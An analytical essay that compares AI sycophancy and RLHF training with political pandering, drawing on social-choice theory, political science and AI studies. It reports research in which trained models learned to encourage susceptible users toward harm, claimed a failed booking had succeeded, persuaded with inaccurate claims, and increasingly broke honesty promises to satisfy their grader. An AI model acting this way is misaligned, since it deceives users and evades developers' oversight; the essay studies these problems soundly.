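Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) proved in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that, under simplifying assumptions, pooled RLHF affects each person's welfare just as if the model picked a random rater for every question and answered as that rater would. They also estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language models' answers. Both RLHF and a model designed to maximise average welfare left some of them worse off than a model that chose between answers at random.

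Wojtowicz and colleagues' remedy is to maximise average welfare while keeping everyone above a chosen floor. In the calculation, this means giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. Average welfare drops as the floor rises, and most of the drop comes from protecting a small number of people. Much like a constitutional guarantee, the floor limits what a majority can do only when somebody stands to lose a lot. But a developer can't apply it using pooled ratings, because they don't show people's separate preferences.

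Small minorities are especially hard to protect. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) compares two methods designed to help the worst-off group. On a film-review task, shrinking the minority from 20% to 1% lowered its average score by 12% under the older method and by 6% under the newer one.

### Pandering to one group at a time

A politician can also please separate groups one by one, at everyone's expense. *Pandering and pork-barrel politics* (Maskin and Tirole, 2019) models an official who can fund a project for any of many groups. Each project costs voters as a whole more than it is worth to the group that receives it. The official cares more about some groups than others, but no group knows how much she cares about it.

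Suppose she would fund projects for 30% of groups if she never had to face voters. To win re-election, she funds them for half. A group that receives a project has a 60% chance of being one of her real favourites, but only a 30% chance of being a favourite of whoever would replace her. Its members therefore have good reason to vote for her, even though they know she is spending to win votes. If each project costs 1.5 and is worth 1 to its group, it wastes 0.5, so the average waste across all groups in the electorate rises from 0.15 to 0.25 per group.

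How much a politician spends also depends on what voters can see. If voters don't know how extravagant she is but can see her total spending, she may hold back. If each group sees only its own project, she has less reason to hold back. A legal cap on spending reduces waste, but it also leads her to cut useful services and hide some of the cost off the government's books.

### Training that finds susceptible users

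Users of an AI model also see only the responses they receive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging them.

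Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when they were no longer described as gullible. This model did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The comparison with pork-barrel spending is an inference and only partly holds. An official needs support from more than half the groups, whereas each extra thumbs-up can raise a model's reward, so training may lead the model to exploit a group far too small to matter in an election. Pork-barrel projects also benefit the groups that receive them, but the model harmed the users it singled out.

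Still, the political model suggests a check. Voters can restrain an official when they see her total spending. Similarly, a developer can look across conversations that no single user sees, for example by giving an AI model the same problem from users with different backgrounds and comparing the advice. Williams and colleagues illustrated the effect this way, using two almost identical users.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. In the therapy setting, adding safety examples to the training data made little difference, even when they were three-quarters of the data. Williams and colleagues also had another model filter harmful conversations out of the data, in one version by applying a list of written principles. This often helped, but no version was clearly best. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and got an error that the user couldn't see. It learned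 to say that the booking had succeeded, but when it was trained with the filter, it learned to talk users out of booking instead. This side effect is much like the hidden costs that a spending cap encourages.

All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, so the results don't indicate how often commercial training has such effects. Paid raters should be harder to exploit individually, since a model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. But paid raters are less likely to share the problems of the users the model is meant to help.

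### Automatic checks, experts and written principles

Developers already base parts of training on something other than raters' approval. Maskin and Tirole's conditions, though meant for governments, also help to show when this is a good idea.

**Automatically checked answers** leave the least room for discretion, because persuasive wording doesn't change the result of a program's check. They suit questions on which raters know little and expertise is expensive. They also solve the problem of slow feedback, but only where somebody can write a reliable test. A check protects a minority only if the people who wrote it thought to include that minority. The easy tests in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment show how much a check's value depends on the people who write it.

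Expert graders are useful when users can't judge an answer and nobody can automate the check. A doctor may notice a dangerous dose in an answer that a patient would have rated highly. But medical expertise gives the doctor no special standing to decide how much pain the patient should accept in order to stay alert.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles raters can play. They can extend the designers' judgement to new cases, provide evidence about facts or a community's views, or exercise authority on behalf of the public. Experts are a good source of evidence about facts. But if a developer keeps only the experts who agree with its own sample answers, they start to extend the developer's judgement instead.

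Maskin and Tirole make a related argument for independent monitors, such as the agency that audits the US government's spending. A monitor who needed voters' approval might also pander, and so fail to expose officials who do. Graders whose pay depended on users' satisfaction would have the same problem.

**Written principles** cover far more than experts or automatic checks can. Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* (2026) the "final authority" on its vision for its Claude models. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document in training to create synthetic data and rank answers. Fortune (2026) reports that the model also criticises and revises its own answers against the principles. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says models should follow a chain of command that includes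 the Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people might disagree.

Principles can protect people whom pooled ratings would neglect. A rule that a chatbot must mention financial aid to any student who might qualify would help low-income students, even if most raters found the information dull. Principles can also cover advice whose results appear only after it has been rated. But somebody has to foresee the problem, and a model may apply a principle badly, as the mixed results with Williams and colleagues' filter suggest.

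Discretion is a harder problem. Azar reports that Anthropic's 2026 constitution moved from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles, but kept some absolute limits, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons. A spokesperson told Fortune that models need to apply broad principles to exercise good judgement in new situations. Narrow rules fail in cases their writers didn't foresee, but broad principles leave more to the judgement of whoever applies them. Maskin and Tirole would give less discretion to decision-makers whom the public can't remove.

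Their argument supports firm rules where a mistake could badly hurt a few people. It gives less reason to put principles ahead of users' preferences on matters such as tone or length, where users are well informed and see the results immediately.

### Who writes the principles

The public has no direct say over Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. Federal judges don't need voters' approval either, but elected presidents and senators choose them, and the judges apply laws that elected legislators wrote. A company writes its own principles, trains its models on them, and has its own interests. For example, one of the three goals in the Model Spec is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate".

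*Position* (2026) nevertheless calls for a non-negotiable floor of principles that comes before people's aggregated preferences, and accepts that this would rule out a great many things people want. The case for a floor is strong where majorities would harm minorities, but it doesn't show that a company should set it.

One reply is that companies make such choices anyway. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that pooled RLHF already gives some people more weight than others, depending on who is in the pool of raters, and distributes harm among them. Outsiders can at least read a written principle and object to it. Both companies have released their documents for anyone to copy and adapt, as OpenAI explains in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. However, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* warns that a good public document would be "cold comfort" if a company trained the models it uses internally on a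 different one.

Companies can also ask the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting principles. The experiment showed that such a process is practical, but it gave the public no power over Anthropic's products, since the company remained free to ignore the result.

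Coyne says that for a group of raters to have real authority, its members should be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer has to agree to accept their decisions even when it disagrees. He compares such a group to a "mini-legislature" and points out that governments already create independent agencies that can make decisions without the government or even supervise it. The developer could still choose the questions, so it would also have to give up some control over the agenda.

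The majority on a representative panel could still outvote a minority. As Halpern and colleagues observe, a constitution is itself made by combining people's preferences, and someone has to resolve conflicts between its principles. In a panel that mirrored the college chatbot's customers, 80% of members would be well off and might see no need for a rule about grants. Giving low-income students enough seats to be heard would help, but they might also need a guarantee that the other members couldn't vote away.

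## When to lead opinion, and whether a model may

Courts and constitutional guarantees protect minorities by taking some decisions away from the majority. An official can also leave a decision with the public and try to change its mind, which is one form of leadership. But a stubborn official, or one in somebody's pay, will also say that she is leading.

### Time to reflect

Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument for leadership in *Federalist No. 71*, published in March 1788 while Americans were deciding whether to adopt the Constitution. Defending a four-year term for the president, he agreed that the "deliberate sense of the community" should govern officials, but not that they must obey "every sudden breeze of passion". People usually intend the public good, he wrote, but they sometimes mistake the means to it, especially when flatterers surround them. When what people want would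 harm their interests, he argued, officials have a duty to "withstand the temporary delusion" and give the public time to think.

Hamilton's argument justifies an official in delaying a measure the public wants, but it gives her little reason to keep refusing if people still want it after cool reflection. The four-year term makes the delay possible because an official who takes an unpopular position early has time to persuade the public before the next election. Hamilton expected officials to become less firm as the election approached, and Huber and Gordon later found a similar pattern among Pennsylvania's judges.

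What Hamilton doesn't provide is a way to distinguish a temporary delusion from a settled opinion that the official happens to dislike.

Beerbohm (2015), in *Is Democratic Leadership Possible?*, considers how representatives could ever be entitled to push back if they should follow citizens' preferences, whether actual or ideal. Some theorists have concluded that democratic leadership is paradoxical. Beerbohm answers that a democratic leader recruits citizens as partners in something they then do together.

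*Democratic Leadership Revisited* (MacKenzie, 2025) explains that, under Beerbohm's theory, a leader and her followers must commit themselves to a shared aim before she coordinates their action. Followers must be free to refuse, so a prison warden who makes decisions "democratically" with the prisoners isn't leading them democratically. A leader also can't win followers over by deceiving or manipulating them.

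MacKenzie accepts the ban on deception but rejects the requirement that an official win people's commitment before acting. People in any constituency disagree, so an official who waited for everyone's commitment would never act. In his view, she may act first if she gives reasons that the people affected might plausibly accept, and if they can remove her. She can rely on their trust in place of reasons for a while, and on good results later.

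Together, these arguments suggest four conditions for leading opinion. The leader must have better information than the people she leads, give her reasons openly (as Pitkin also required), and not manipulate anyone. The people she leads must also be able to judge later what she did and act on that judgement.

### Canada's sales tax

MacKenzie's main example is the Goods and Services Tax, which Brian Mulroney's Progressive Conservative government introduced in Canada in 1991. It replaced a tax on manufacturers that most shoppers never saw because it was included in the price of goods. The new 7% tax appeared on the bill, and by some estimates, 80% of people opposed it.

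Mulroney could reasonably claim to be better informed than voters. The old tax fell on the materials that exporters used, which put Canadian exports at a disadvantage just as his government was opening trade with the United States. It also favoured imports, because the government taxed them at the border, before importers added many of their costs. Mulroney predicted that voters would never accept that the new tax merely replaced one they had never heard of.

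Mulroney did less well on openness. His finance minister, Michael Wilson, had begun discussing the tax with him in 1987, but the party's 1988 election manifesto didn't mention it. The government made its case only after it had won. MacKenzie concludes that Mulroney didn't lie to or manipulate anyone, and Mulroney did defend the tax in public once he had proposed it. But voters heard little about it during the election, when they could most easily have stopped it. By Beerbohm's standard this wasn't democratic leadership, because the public had made no commitment to the tax before the government imposed it.

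To get the bill through the Senate, Mulroney used an archaic constitutional rule to appoint eight extra senators. Critics called this undemocratic. He replied that letting an unelected chamber block the bill would have been worse.

Voters did get to judge him. His popularity fell to 12% in November 1992, and he announced his departure three months later. In the October 1993 election, his party went from 154 seats to 2. The tax was only part of the reason, since the party was also losing ground to the Reform Party in the west and to separatists in Quebec. The Liberals, who won, had promised to eliminate the tax, but they kept it. A later Conservative government cut it to 5%.

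MacKenzie thinks history has largely vindicated Mulroney. The tax's survival is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because any government that needs revenue has a reason to keep a tax. Canadians had removed the leader and elected the Liberals, who promised to scrap his tax but kept it. Voters re-elected the Liberals in 1997 anyway, perhaps because they had come to accept the tax or because they cared more about other things.

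Four years may also be too short for the kind of leadership Hamilton wanted. Mulroney said he was making policy "for the country in 10 years", but the next election was less than three years away.

### Whether voters follow

Mulroney gave his reasons and persuaded few people. Other politicians have changed people's minds while giving hardly any reasons at all.

In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, Broockman and Butler (2017) worked with eight Democratic state legislators from one Midwestern state. For each legislator, they picked the four positions likely to be hardest to persuade voters to accept, such as raising the minimum wage or decriminalising marijuana, and asked voters in the district for their views. The legislators then sent official letters with randomly varied contents. In the week after the letters arrived, an apparently unrelated telephone survey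 asked the voters for their views again.

One legislator's letters stated his position and briefly argued for it. Among voters who had not already agreed with him, those he sent a letter were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree. The other seven legislators sent voters a letter that took no position, one that stated a position with barely any justification, or one that argued for it at length. On a scale from 0 (disagreement) to 100 (agreement), the bare statement moved voters about 4 points towards the legislator and the long argument moved them about 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Voters who had opposed the position thought no worse of the legislator for taking it.

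No opponent rebutted these letters, whereas Canada's opposition parties attacked the sales tax for years. A voter who reads one letter about a state pension plan may adopt her representative's view because nobody has given her another. Broockman and Butler also reached only 33% of the original respondents for the follow-up survey in the first experiment and 41% in the second.

In *Follow the Leader?*, Lenz (2012) found a similar tendency in election campaigns. He used repeated surveys of the same people to see whether their vote or their view of a policy changed first. Voters who learned that their favourite candidate disagreed with them rarely switched candidates and more often adopted the candidate's view. They chose candidates mainly for other reasons, such as the state of the economy.

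A single survey is less convincing on this point than the repeated interviews, which show the order of events. In YouGov's *Informed voters should see psychiatrists*, Lenz reported that among Americans who knew where the parties stood on abortion, 74% of those who thought it should always be legal approved of President Obama's handling of the war in Afghanistan, compared with 14% of those who thought it should never be legal. Lenz takes this as a sign that people adjusted their opinions to fit their vote. But people who follow politics closely may have picked the party they already agreed with on both issues.

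In an interview with Chipman, Broockman called voters' deference "very good news", because representatives would be of little use if they always did what the majority wanted. If he is right, some officials pander to avoid a punishment that voters would not impose. But voters who follow a legislator without hearing her reasons might follow a badly informed one just as readily, and that is not the partnership Beerbohm has in mind.

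Leaders can also mislead constituents without lying, as the senators' tailored letters about immigration showed. Grose, Malhotra and Van Houweling (2015) report in *Explaining Explanations* that senators replied to opponents as often as to supporters, so they weren't avoiding people who disagreed with them. A ban on false statements would allow such letters, so the condition against manipulation has to cover the overall impression a leader creates.

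### Correcting, advising and persuading

A model can disagree with a user about a fact, a plan, or a contested political or moral question. Hamilton and Beerbohm wrote about politicians, but if we apply their conditions to models, the answers differ across these cases.

**Correcting a factual error** is the easiest to defend. If a user attributes Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, the model has better information and can give its reasons in a sentence, and the user can look up the poem. Corrections are harder to defend when the fact has political implications. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions in three-round conversations. It was told to argue for the consensus among academic economists without inventing evidence or deceiving anyone. It was less persuasive when people thought it was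 politically biased. So if a model becomes known for taking sides, users may stop believing its factual corrections.

**Advising against a plan** meets the conditions only in part. The man who wants to put his savings into a café may have less information than the model about how soon cafés break even, but he knows far more about what the café means to him. The model can give its estimate and explain it. It shouldn't exaggerate the failure rate to scare him off, because that would be manipulation, even if he would be better off without the café.

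The model could apply Hamilton's idea of buying time by suggesting that the user run a market stall for a month before he signs a lease. He would learn something about his customers and make the decision himself after the first excitement had passed.

He might also follow the advice without reading the reasons. Drawing on the political scientist Richard Fenno, MacKenzie describes trust as temporarily putting oneself in someone else's hands. MacKenzie thinks trust can justify acting without explanation if it doesn't rest on deception and people can later withdraw it. Trust that a model has gained through flattery doesn't meet this standard. In Cheng and Lee's experiments, people trusted a model more when it endorsed what they had done, though the endorsement wasn't evidence of how good its advice was.

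**Moving someone's view on a contested question** is the hardest to justify. Hamilton thought that people usually intend the public good but go wrong about the means. Most political questions involve both ends and means. Suppose a user asks whether her state should raise the minimum wage. The model may know more than she does about how past increases affected employment, and it can correct her figures if they are wrong. But she also has to decide how much a pay rise for some workers matters compared with lost jobs for others, and it is unclear what it would mean for the model to be better informed about that.

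The user also has fewer ways to judge the model afterwards. When a legislator writes to a whole district, an opponent can get the letter and reply to it. The user's conversation is private, and she may not notice how much it has changed her views.

Slavery raises a serious objection to leaving contested questions alone. Americans were bitterly divided over it in 1850, and an adviser who presented both sides evenly would have served them badly. Some of the most admired leaders refused to treat such a question as open. But a developer that trains its model to lead on moral questions has to decide which side is right, and a developer in 1850 might have chosen the wrong one. A model can still give users the arguments and facts that would help them see their own mistake, including the testimony of people whom the majority ignores. This is slower than telling users what to think, but it doesn't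 depend on the developer being right.

### What happens when models try to persuade

Two groups of researchers published large experiments in 2025 on whether models can change political views. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They instructed the models to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

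A conversation with GPT-4o moved people about 9 points, compared with 6 points for a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained, or 3 to 4 points. That is close to the effect of one letter from a legislator after a week, though the scales and settings differ too much for a precise comparison.

Hackenburg and colleagues then looked at what made models more persuasive, and whether it affected the share of their claims that were accurate:

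| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 | Rose with size when later training was the same |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | Fell from 78% to 62% for one version of GPT-4o |
| Reward model for persuasion, on open models | +2.3 | Fell by 2 percentage points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | Fell by 13 percentage points |
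| Personal information about the user | +0.4 | Not reported |

The reward model in the third row resembles the one in RLHF, but it predicted how far each reply would change the user's mind, not how much a rater would like it. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. With this method, a small open model became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Much the same technique can therefore make a model pander or lead, depending on what the reward model predicts.

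The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Appeals to people's moral values worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

The models' arguments became less reliable as they grew in number, which makes this less like leadership by open argument than it sounds. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among those who disagreed at the start. Those conversations contained an average of 22.5 checkable claims, more than most people could check in nine minutes, and 30% of the claims, or nearly seven per conversation, were inaccurate.

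The inaccurate claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, its accuracy fell further but it didn't become more persuasive. A developer could therefore require accuracy without necessarily making a model much less persuasive. This helps anyone who wants models to correct errors, but it also means accuracy rules alone won't stop a model from changing people's political views.

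In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied models that argued for one of the leading candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a conversation of about six minutes moved Americans' support for a candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents.

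Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, so it is unclear how well the results apply to real campaigns. Outside a study, people may end a conversation they hadn't agreed to, or be less critical because they don't realise the model is arguing for one side. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, warned in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". The senators' letters misled people in much the same way.

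Newer systems are more persuasive still. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts.

### Rules on political opinion

Developers have mostly told their models not to lead opinion on political questions. In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to give balanced information on contested questions, to use neutral terms, and by default not to volunteer opinions on the most divisive issues. It adds that this doesn't excuse false balance or silence about uncomfortable facts. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to steer users towards an agenda of their own and, by default, to take an objective point of view. Its models may write persuasive political material on request, but not material that manipulates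 a particular person or group by exploiting their characteristics.

These rules fit the distinction between means and ends fairly well, because they let a model correct a false claim about the minimum wage without telling the user how to vote. The rule against targeting is less reassuring, because a campaign that obeyed it would lose little of its power to persuade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, personal information about the user added less than half a point of persuasion, while a general instruction to use facts and evidence added more than two points.

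The developer also has to decide which questions count as contested. If it treats a settled factual question as contested, users get false balance. If it treats a real moral dispute as settled, its model may argue for one side while appearing to correct an error.

### Sycophantic advice can still reduce polarisation

A model that favours its users' views may still move users away from those views. Cheng and Reshidi cite a 2026 study by Conlon and Schwardmann, who found that AI advice made people's choices less polarised on average even though the advice was measurably sycophantic.

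A simple example shows how both can be true. Two people rate a policy at 20 and 80 out of 100, and a model that knows neither person's view would rate it at 50. When the model knows their views, it leans towards each of them, recommending 40 to the first and 60 to the second. If each moves halfway to the advice, they end up at 30 and 70, and the gap shrinks from 60 points to 40. Unslanted advice would have reduced it to 30, so the model's sycophancy left them 10 points further apart, but they are still closer together than they would have been without any advice.

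This is consistent with Cheng and Lee's finding that people were surer they were in the right after endorsement than after disapproval. In the example, the model is always more moderate than the user. If it had told the person at 80 that she was entirely right, she would have had no reason to move towards the middle and might have become more certain.

Less polarised choices aren't always better. If the evidence supports a rating of 80, the advice has improved one person's view and worsened the other's.

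### Disagreeing to look independent

A model can also err by disagreeing too much. It overcorrects if the user's view pushes its answer away from that view. For example, a user correctly says that Donne wrote "Song", and the model suggests that somebody else wrote it, though it would have named Donne if asked neutrally. The political counterpart is fake leadership.

Politicians can have a reason to disagree with voters for show. Chipman describes a model by the political economist Steve Callander, in which some candidates will say anything to win. If they all repeat what voters want to hear, a candidate can stand out by taking a less popular position, because voters see doing so as a sign of sincerity. Callander's candidate may be sincere, but an insincere one could copy her.

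A model could develop a similar habit without anyone intending it. Raters who have heard about sycophancy may take disagreement as a sign of honesty and reward it even when the user is right. Under Cheng and Reshidi's theory, a company also has a reason to make its model exaggerate its differences with users if users check every answer equally often.

A careless test for sycophancy could also encourage overcorrection. If a developer tests a model only on users who are wrong, a model that contradicts everyone would get a perfect score. But suppose that in real use, 80 out of 100 users are right. If extra pushback corrects 10 of the 20 who are wrong but misleads 16 of the 80 who are right, it creates more errors than it fixes. To catch this, the developer has to include users who are right and compare the model's answers with its answers to neutral questions.

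A Pander Score below zero, like those of the two older Claude models, is a sign of overcorrection. For example, a model with a score of −5 that expressed 30% confidence in a claim to an average doubter would express about 27% to an average believer. The highest-scoring flagship model moved much further in the other direction, so pandering was the larger problem in the models tested.

An average can hide overcorrection, though. If a model leaned towards users on half of all claims and equally far away from them on the other half, its average score would be zero. Separate results for each subject would help, especially for politics, where a developer trying to avoid flattery might train its model to push back harder than the evidence warrants.

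Experts also disagree about what developers should correct. In a 2026 survey by Ye and colleagues, cited by Cheng and Reshidi, experts agreed that sycophancy was a significant problem but differed substantially on which behaviours counted as sycophantic. A benchmark by Raux and colleagues measures the substance of answers separately from their tone. A developer that treats warmth itself as sycophancy could make a model ruder to the man with the café without making it more accurate about when he will break even.

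## Where the comparison between officials and models breaks down

Few writers compare officials with AI models directly. Cheng and Reshidi come close, because they set AI sycophancy beside economists' models of reputation and pandering and explain where their own model differs. Most of the comparison is an inference, though, and writing it out as an argument makes its weak points easier to find:

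1. Elections make officials depend on the approval of people who often know less than they do and who judge before the results are in.
2. Officials in that position sometimes pander, and changing how or when people judge them can make them pander less.
3. RLHF puts models in much the same position.
4. The reasons why officials pander, and why the remedies work on them, also apply to models.
5. Models will therefore pander in the same conditions as officials, and the same remedies will work.

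The premise about elections is sound. The claim that officials pander is strongly supported by theory but less so by evidence, because the best studies show officials moving towards voters without showing what those officials believed. RLHF puts models in a similar position, but only for the part of their training that relies on ratings.

Sharma and colleagues measured pandering in models directly, as did Botas and colleagues, so that part of the conclusion no longer has to be inferred from the behaviour of governors. The comparison still matters for the remedies, such as waiting for results, making some decisions independent of approval and exposing decisions to scrutiny. Whether these remedies carry over to models depends mostly on whether officials and models pander for the same reasons, which is the weakest of the argument's four premises.

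### Pandering without wanting approval

The official in Maskin and Tirole's model panders when staying in office matters more to her than the legacy she wants to leave. Shapira and colleagues explain pandering in AI models without assuming either motive. Their theory requires only the answers a model starts out giving, a reward score for each answer, and how strongly the model is optimised for those scores. They argue that optimisation can amplify a bias in the scores but can't create one, so the bias must come from the reward.

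*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that a trait can spread even when it plays no part in the reward function. The paper uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to track how selection changes a population. In its simplest form, the equation is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,\,z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z$ is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, $\bar{z}$ is the share of answers with the trait, and $w$ is the weight training gives to an answer. If $w$ is $e^{sr}$, where $s$ is the strength of optimisation and $r$ is the answer's score, this is Shapira and colleagues' formula for the change in agreement. In one experiment, a small simulated policy learned from a reward that depended only on the quality of its actions. The trait became more common when its correlation with quality was positive and less common when it was negative.

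Agreement could spread in the same way. Suppose raters reward only correct answers, and half of a model's draft answers are correct. Users are often right, so 70% of the correct drafts agree with the user, compared with 40% of the incorrect ones. If a correct answer scores one point more and the optimisation strength is 1, training raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 73% and the share that agree with the user from 55% to 62%, although no rater preferred agreement. If the model picks up agreement as a general habit, it may also agree with users who are wrong.

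Maskin and Tirole expect officials to pander less on the most important questions, because officials care more about getting those right than about staying in office. This lesson applies less well to models, which have no such motive. A model will be firmer about chest pain than about which film to watch only if its training made it so.

The case for keeping decisions away from approval is also weaker for models. An official whom voters can't remove does what she prefers, which serves them well if she probably shares their aims. A language model trained without ratings is shaped only by learning to continue web text and by whatever other training its developers chose. Sharma and colleagues found some sycophancy even before reinforcement learning began. Training a model without ratings removes one cause of pandering, but it doesn't make the model act in the public's interest.

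### Models that follow their grader

Some models behave as if approval were their aim. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its output) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to recognise because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, it behaves just like a model that follows the developers' intentions.

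The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore created conflicts between the grader and other authorities. They trained two copies of a model on roughly 9,000 invented documents each, including memos, news articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then compared how often each copy used double quotation marks:

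$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

Here $R_1$ is the share of programs with mostly double quotation marks when the grader preferred them, and $R_2$ is the share when users did. A positive gap means that the model followed the grader's preference over the users'. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to satisfy one known authority, and the method correctly identified that authority.

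They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that aimed to increase its capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, it was the reverse.

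| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version resembles a politician who keeps or breaks her word depending on the latest poll. Training a different model to cheat on tests also made it more sensitive to the grader, raising its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

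These results support only part of the comparison with politics. The grader in the documents was an automated scorer, not a person a model might flatter, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the situations they tested, which mostly involved code. They suggest that a model might rely on habits that satisfy users in ordinary chat and reason about its grader only in tasks that resemble its training. The effect may not be general even in coding. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course participant writing as vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and didn't replicate the effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training to show the effect, or o3's training run may have been unusual.

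Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, addresses why such traits spread. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Arguments about why traits spread have mostly been qualitative, and the framework is meant to let researchers compare and test them with measurements.

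*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, uses a toy model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose an AI model gets 1,000 rounds of practice. If every round involves the same kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can get as much practice as a habit of working out what the grader wants. If the rounds are split equally among 100 kinds of task, each specialised trick gets at most 10 rounds, but the general habit can still get 1,000. For the argument to hold, the habit has to raise the model's score and carry over between tasks at least as well as the tricks do. The essay acknowledges that some of its assumptions are unrealistic. A model can also score well without representing reward, in the extreme case by memorising a good action for every situation it meets in training.

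Where reward-seeking does occur, developers have even more reason than voters not to rely on discipline alone. In Maskin and Tirole's model, fear of the voters can make an official with different aims behave well until her final term, when she does as she likes. They also mention evidence that American governors who face term limits behave differently from those who don't. Højmark and colleagues similarly warn that a reward-seeking model's good behaviour under grading may not continue where grading is absent, flawed or powerless. Voters have some chance to select an official who shares their aims before she reaches her final term. Developers may have no such chance, because a reward-seeking model and one that follows their intentions can get the same scores throughout training.

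### Judging the answer or judging the model

Voters look at a policy for signs of an official's ability or aims, because they are choosing who will make the next decision. A paid rater who compares two answers only has to pick the better one and doesn't have to infer anything about the model.

Lessons that depend on what voters infer about officials are weaker for models. Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts found that officials pander most when an election is close, but a rater comparing responses is not judging an incumbent who is ahead or behind. Fake leadership works only if evaluators take an unpopular choice as a sign of talent. Raters would do that only if they had started to treat disagreement as a mark of honesty.

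Without these inferences, pandering may also go further in models than it does in politics. Officials gain less from pandering when voters understand that officials pander, which is why less able officials in the earlier example did it only some of the time. A rater who slightly prefers agreement may keep preferring it however common it becomes, so the main limit on a model's pandering is the penalty developers impose for moving away from the starting model.

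Users are more like voters than paid raters are, because they do judge a model by its answers, which puts the company in the official's position. As Cheng and Reshidi point out, a company may advertise that its model answers 96% of graduate-level mathematics questions correctly, but users can't tell much from this about how well the model handles their taxes. They have to judge that from the answers they get, and they stop using the model once they are convinced that it is less reliable than advertised.

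Wanting to look competent doesn't always lead to agreement. Cheng and Reshidi cite work by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen in which experts who know their own ability have a reason to exaggerate, while forecasters who don't know theirs are too cautious. Wanting to look fair can also distort advice. Maskin and Tirole describe a model by Stephen Morris in which an adviser shares the aims of the person she advises but withholds the truth because it might make her look racist. A company that feared accusations of political bias could have a similar reason to make its model avoid an accurate answer.

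### An answer for one person

An official's policy binds everyone, including those who opposed it, while a model's answer usually goes to one person, who can ignore it, ask again or try another model.

This weakens one argument for letting the better-informed party decide, which is that a lone voter has little reason to study policy. Maskin and Tirole quote the economist Joseph Schumpeter's complaint that the average citizen puts less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge. The man with the café has much more reason to check his figures, because he will lose his own savings if they are wrong. But people with a stake may still not want honest advice. Cheng and Lee's participants rated the endorsing model more highly even when they discussed their own conflicts.

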